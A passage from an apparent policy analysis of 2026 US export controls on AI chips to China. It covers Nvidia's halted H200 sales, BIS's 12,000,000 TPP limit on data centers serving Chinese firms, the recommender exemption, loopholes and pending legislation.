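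Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. That would be about 80,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran had estimated that the 50 percent cap would allow almost a million. In the last quarter before the April 2025 restrictions, Nvidia's H20 sales were worth almost twice as much as the Hopper sales Reuters reported.

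On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The company's chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing its market, a phrase that could refer to either government (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The number of applications BIS refused is not public.

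Before the policy began, IFP estimated how unlimited H200 exports would affect the American lead in newly produced AI computing power. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much of this computing power as China in 2026. Unlimited exports would reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely American companies used 4-bit arithmetic. Actual sales were far lower, so the estimate describes only what the policy could have allowed.

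### The data center limit in numbers of chips

BIS's November rule concerns chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a license to send 3A090 chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China.

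The table shows how many chips of one type a data center could provide without exceeding the limit. For the B300, it uses the fastest version, which has a TPP of 60,000.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Combined 8-bit speed, million trillion operations per second | Combined memory bandwidth, million GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4992 | 2,403 | 1.50 | 4.9 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 1.50 | 2.5 |
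| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 1.50 | 3.6 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

The limit allows the same total 8-bit speed for each chip in the first four rows because those chips all reach their highest score at 8 bits, while the B300 reaches its highest score at 4 bits. If the limit used the B300's 8-bit score of 40,000, it would allow 300 B300s instead of 200. A Chinese company that trains in 8 bits therefore gets a third less computing power from a data center that reaches the limit with B300s than from one that reaches it with H100s. It also gets less memory bandwidth.

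Perhaps few developers need a chip's 4-bit speed for training. IFP wrote in December 2025 that most training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic and based its main comparisons on 8-bit speeds, although it expected 4-bit use to grow.

BIS may have started from 200 B300s, which add up to exactly 12,000,000. The match is weak evidence, though, because other chip counts can also produce a number this round. For example, 2,500 chips at the 3A090 limit of 4800 give the same total.

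The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the new limit. The limit would allow 757 H800s, which would have taken about five months to train V3 instead of less than two.

The limit is much less restrictive for running models. At the rate LMSYS measured for a DeepSeek model, 94 servers with eight H100s each would generate about 2.1 million tokens per second. This estimate leaves out the servers needed to process prompts.

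BIS had included a smaller aggregate figure in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule required advance notice of shipments totaling 3,200,000 TPP or more under one license exception, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. That is about 202 H100s. The older figure triggered a notice about a shipment, while the new one triggers a license requirement based on who uses the chips.

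### What counts toward the limit

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up TPP across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

The control also applies when the use of a chip changes after export. Suppose an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company. The operator would need a license at that point, even if someone else had imported the chips. Operators that already exceeded the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

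Only chips that fall under 3A090, and products containing them, require this license, so the new limit has the same gaps as the old ones. An operator could apparently fill a building with chips just below the thresholds, such as H20s, without needing the license.

### BIS's reasons and the recommender exemption

BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of the license requirement for shipments to Chinese companies' offices abroad. The agency wants to restrict computing power large enough to train or run advanced models, and it lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation as possible uses.

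BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show a customer, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption could help companies such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. But a chip's TPP does not depend on what the chip is used for, so a data center operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

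Getting that information can be intrusive. Tang and Tran say that working out a customer's activity from usage patterns is much more sensitive than checking where a chip is. A data center could instead ask for a written assurance, but that would make it easier to lie.

### Objections to the limit

Nine months before the rule, Tang and Tran warned that companies could avoid thresholds like this one by spreading work over many small rentals. Some experts they consulted thought the threshold would have to be ten times lower if a job could be split across ten clusters. Under the November limit, ten unlinked data centers could together provide a Chinese company with 7,570 H100s.

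How much this helps depends on the work. Separate sites can answer users' questions or generate attempts for reinforcement learning almost independently. For a single large training run, they would have to keep exchanging results, which would slow the run and might make the sites "linked data centers" under the rule.

A lower threshold would make splitting harder but would require data centers to monitor more customers, including universities and startups with ordinary projects. Other experts in the same discussions thought a well-chosen threshold would affect few of these customers, because typical projects use far less computing power than the largest training runs. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up sites key issues for public comments.

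*No Red Flags*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), describes a larger gap. Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The analysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is equivalent to roughly 750,000 B200s at about two kilowatts per chip, the rate for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. The estimate relies partly on private sources, but if it is even roughly right, smuggling matters far more than any one data center near the limit.

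Some also object to how the government made the rule. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable". BIS had long treated such access as outside these regulations.

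### Early effects

The market reacted before BIS could have decided many applications. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. A week after the rule took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian operators were trying to find American customers for their computing power.

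These reports don't show what effect the 12,000,000 limit had by itself. On the same day, BIS added a license requirement for the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil. That requirement applies to any quantity, so it is a better explanation for the halted shipments. The search for new tenants is consistent with the limit on Chinese customers.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's legal authority to cloud computing. The House of Representatives had passed it by February 2026, and on December 4 Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation. The bill would not set a TPP limit. According to Tang and Tran, it could give BIS a clearer basis for restricting foreign customers' use of data centers inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

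The two proposals to put chip thresholds into law, Moolenaar's SCALE Act and Mast's amendment, had not changed 3A090 by early December. They would affect the January policy differently, because only Mast's text clearly allows H200 licenses.
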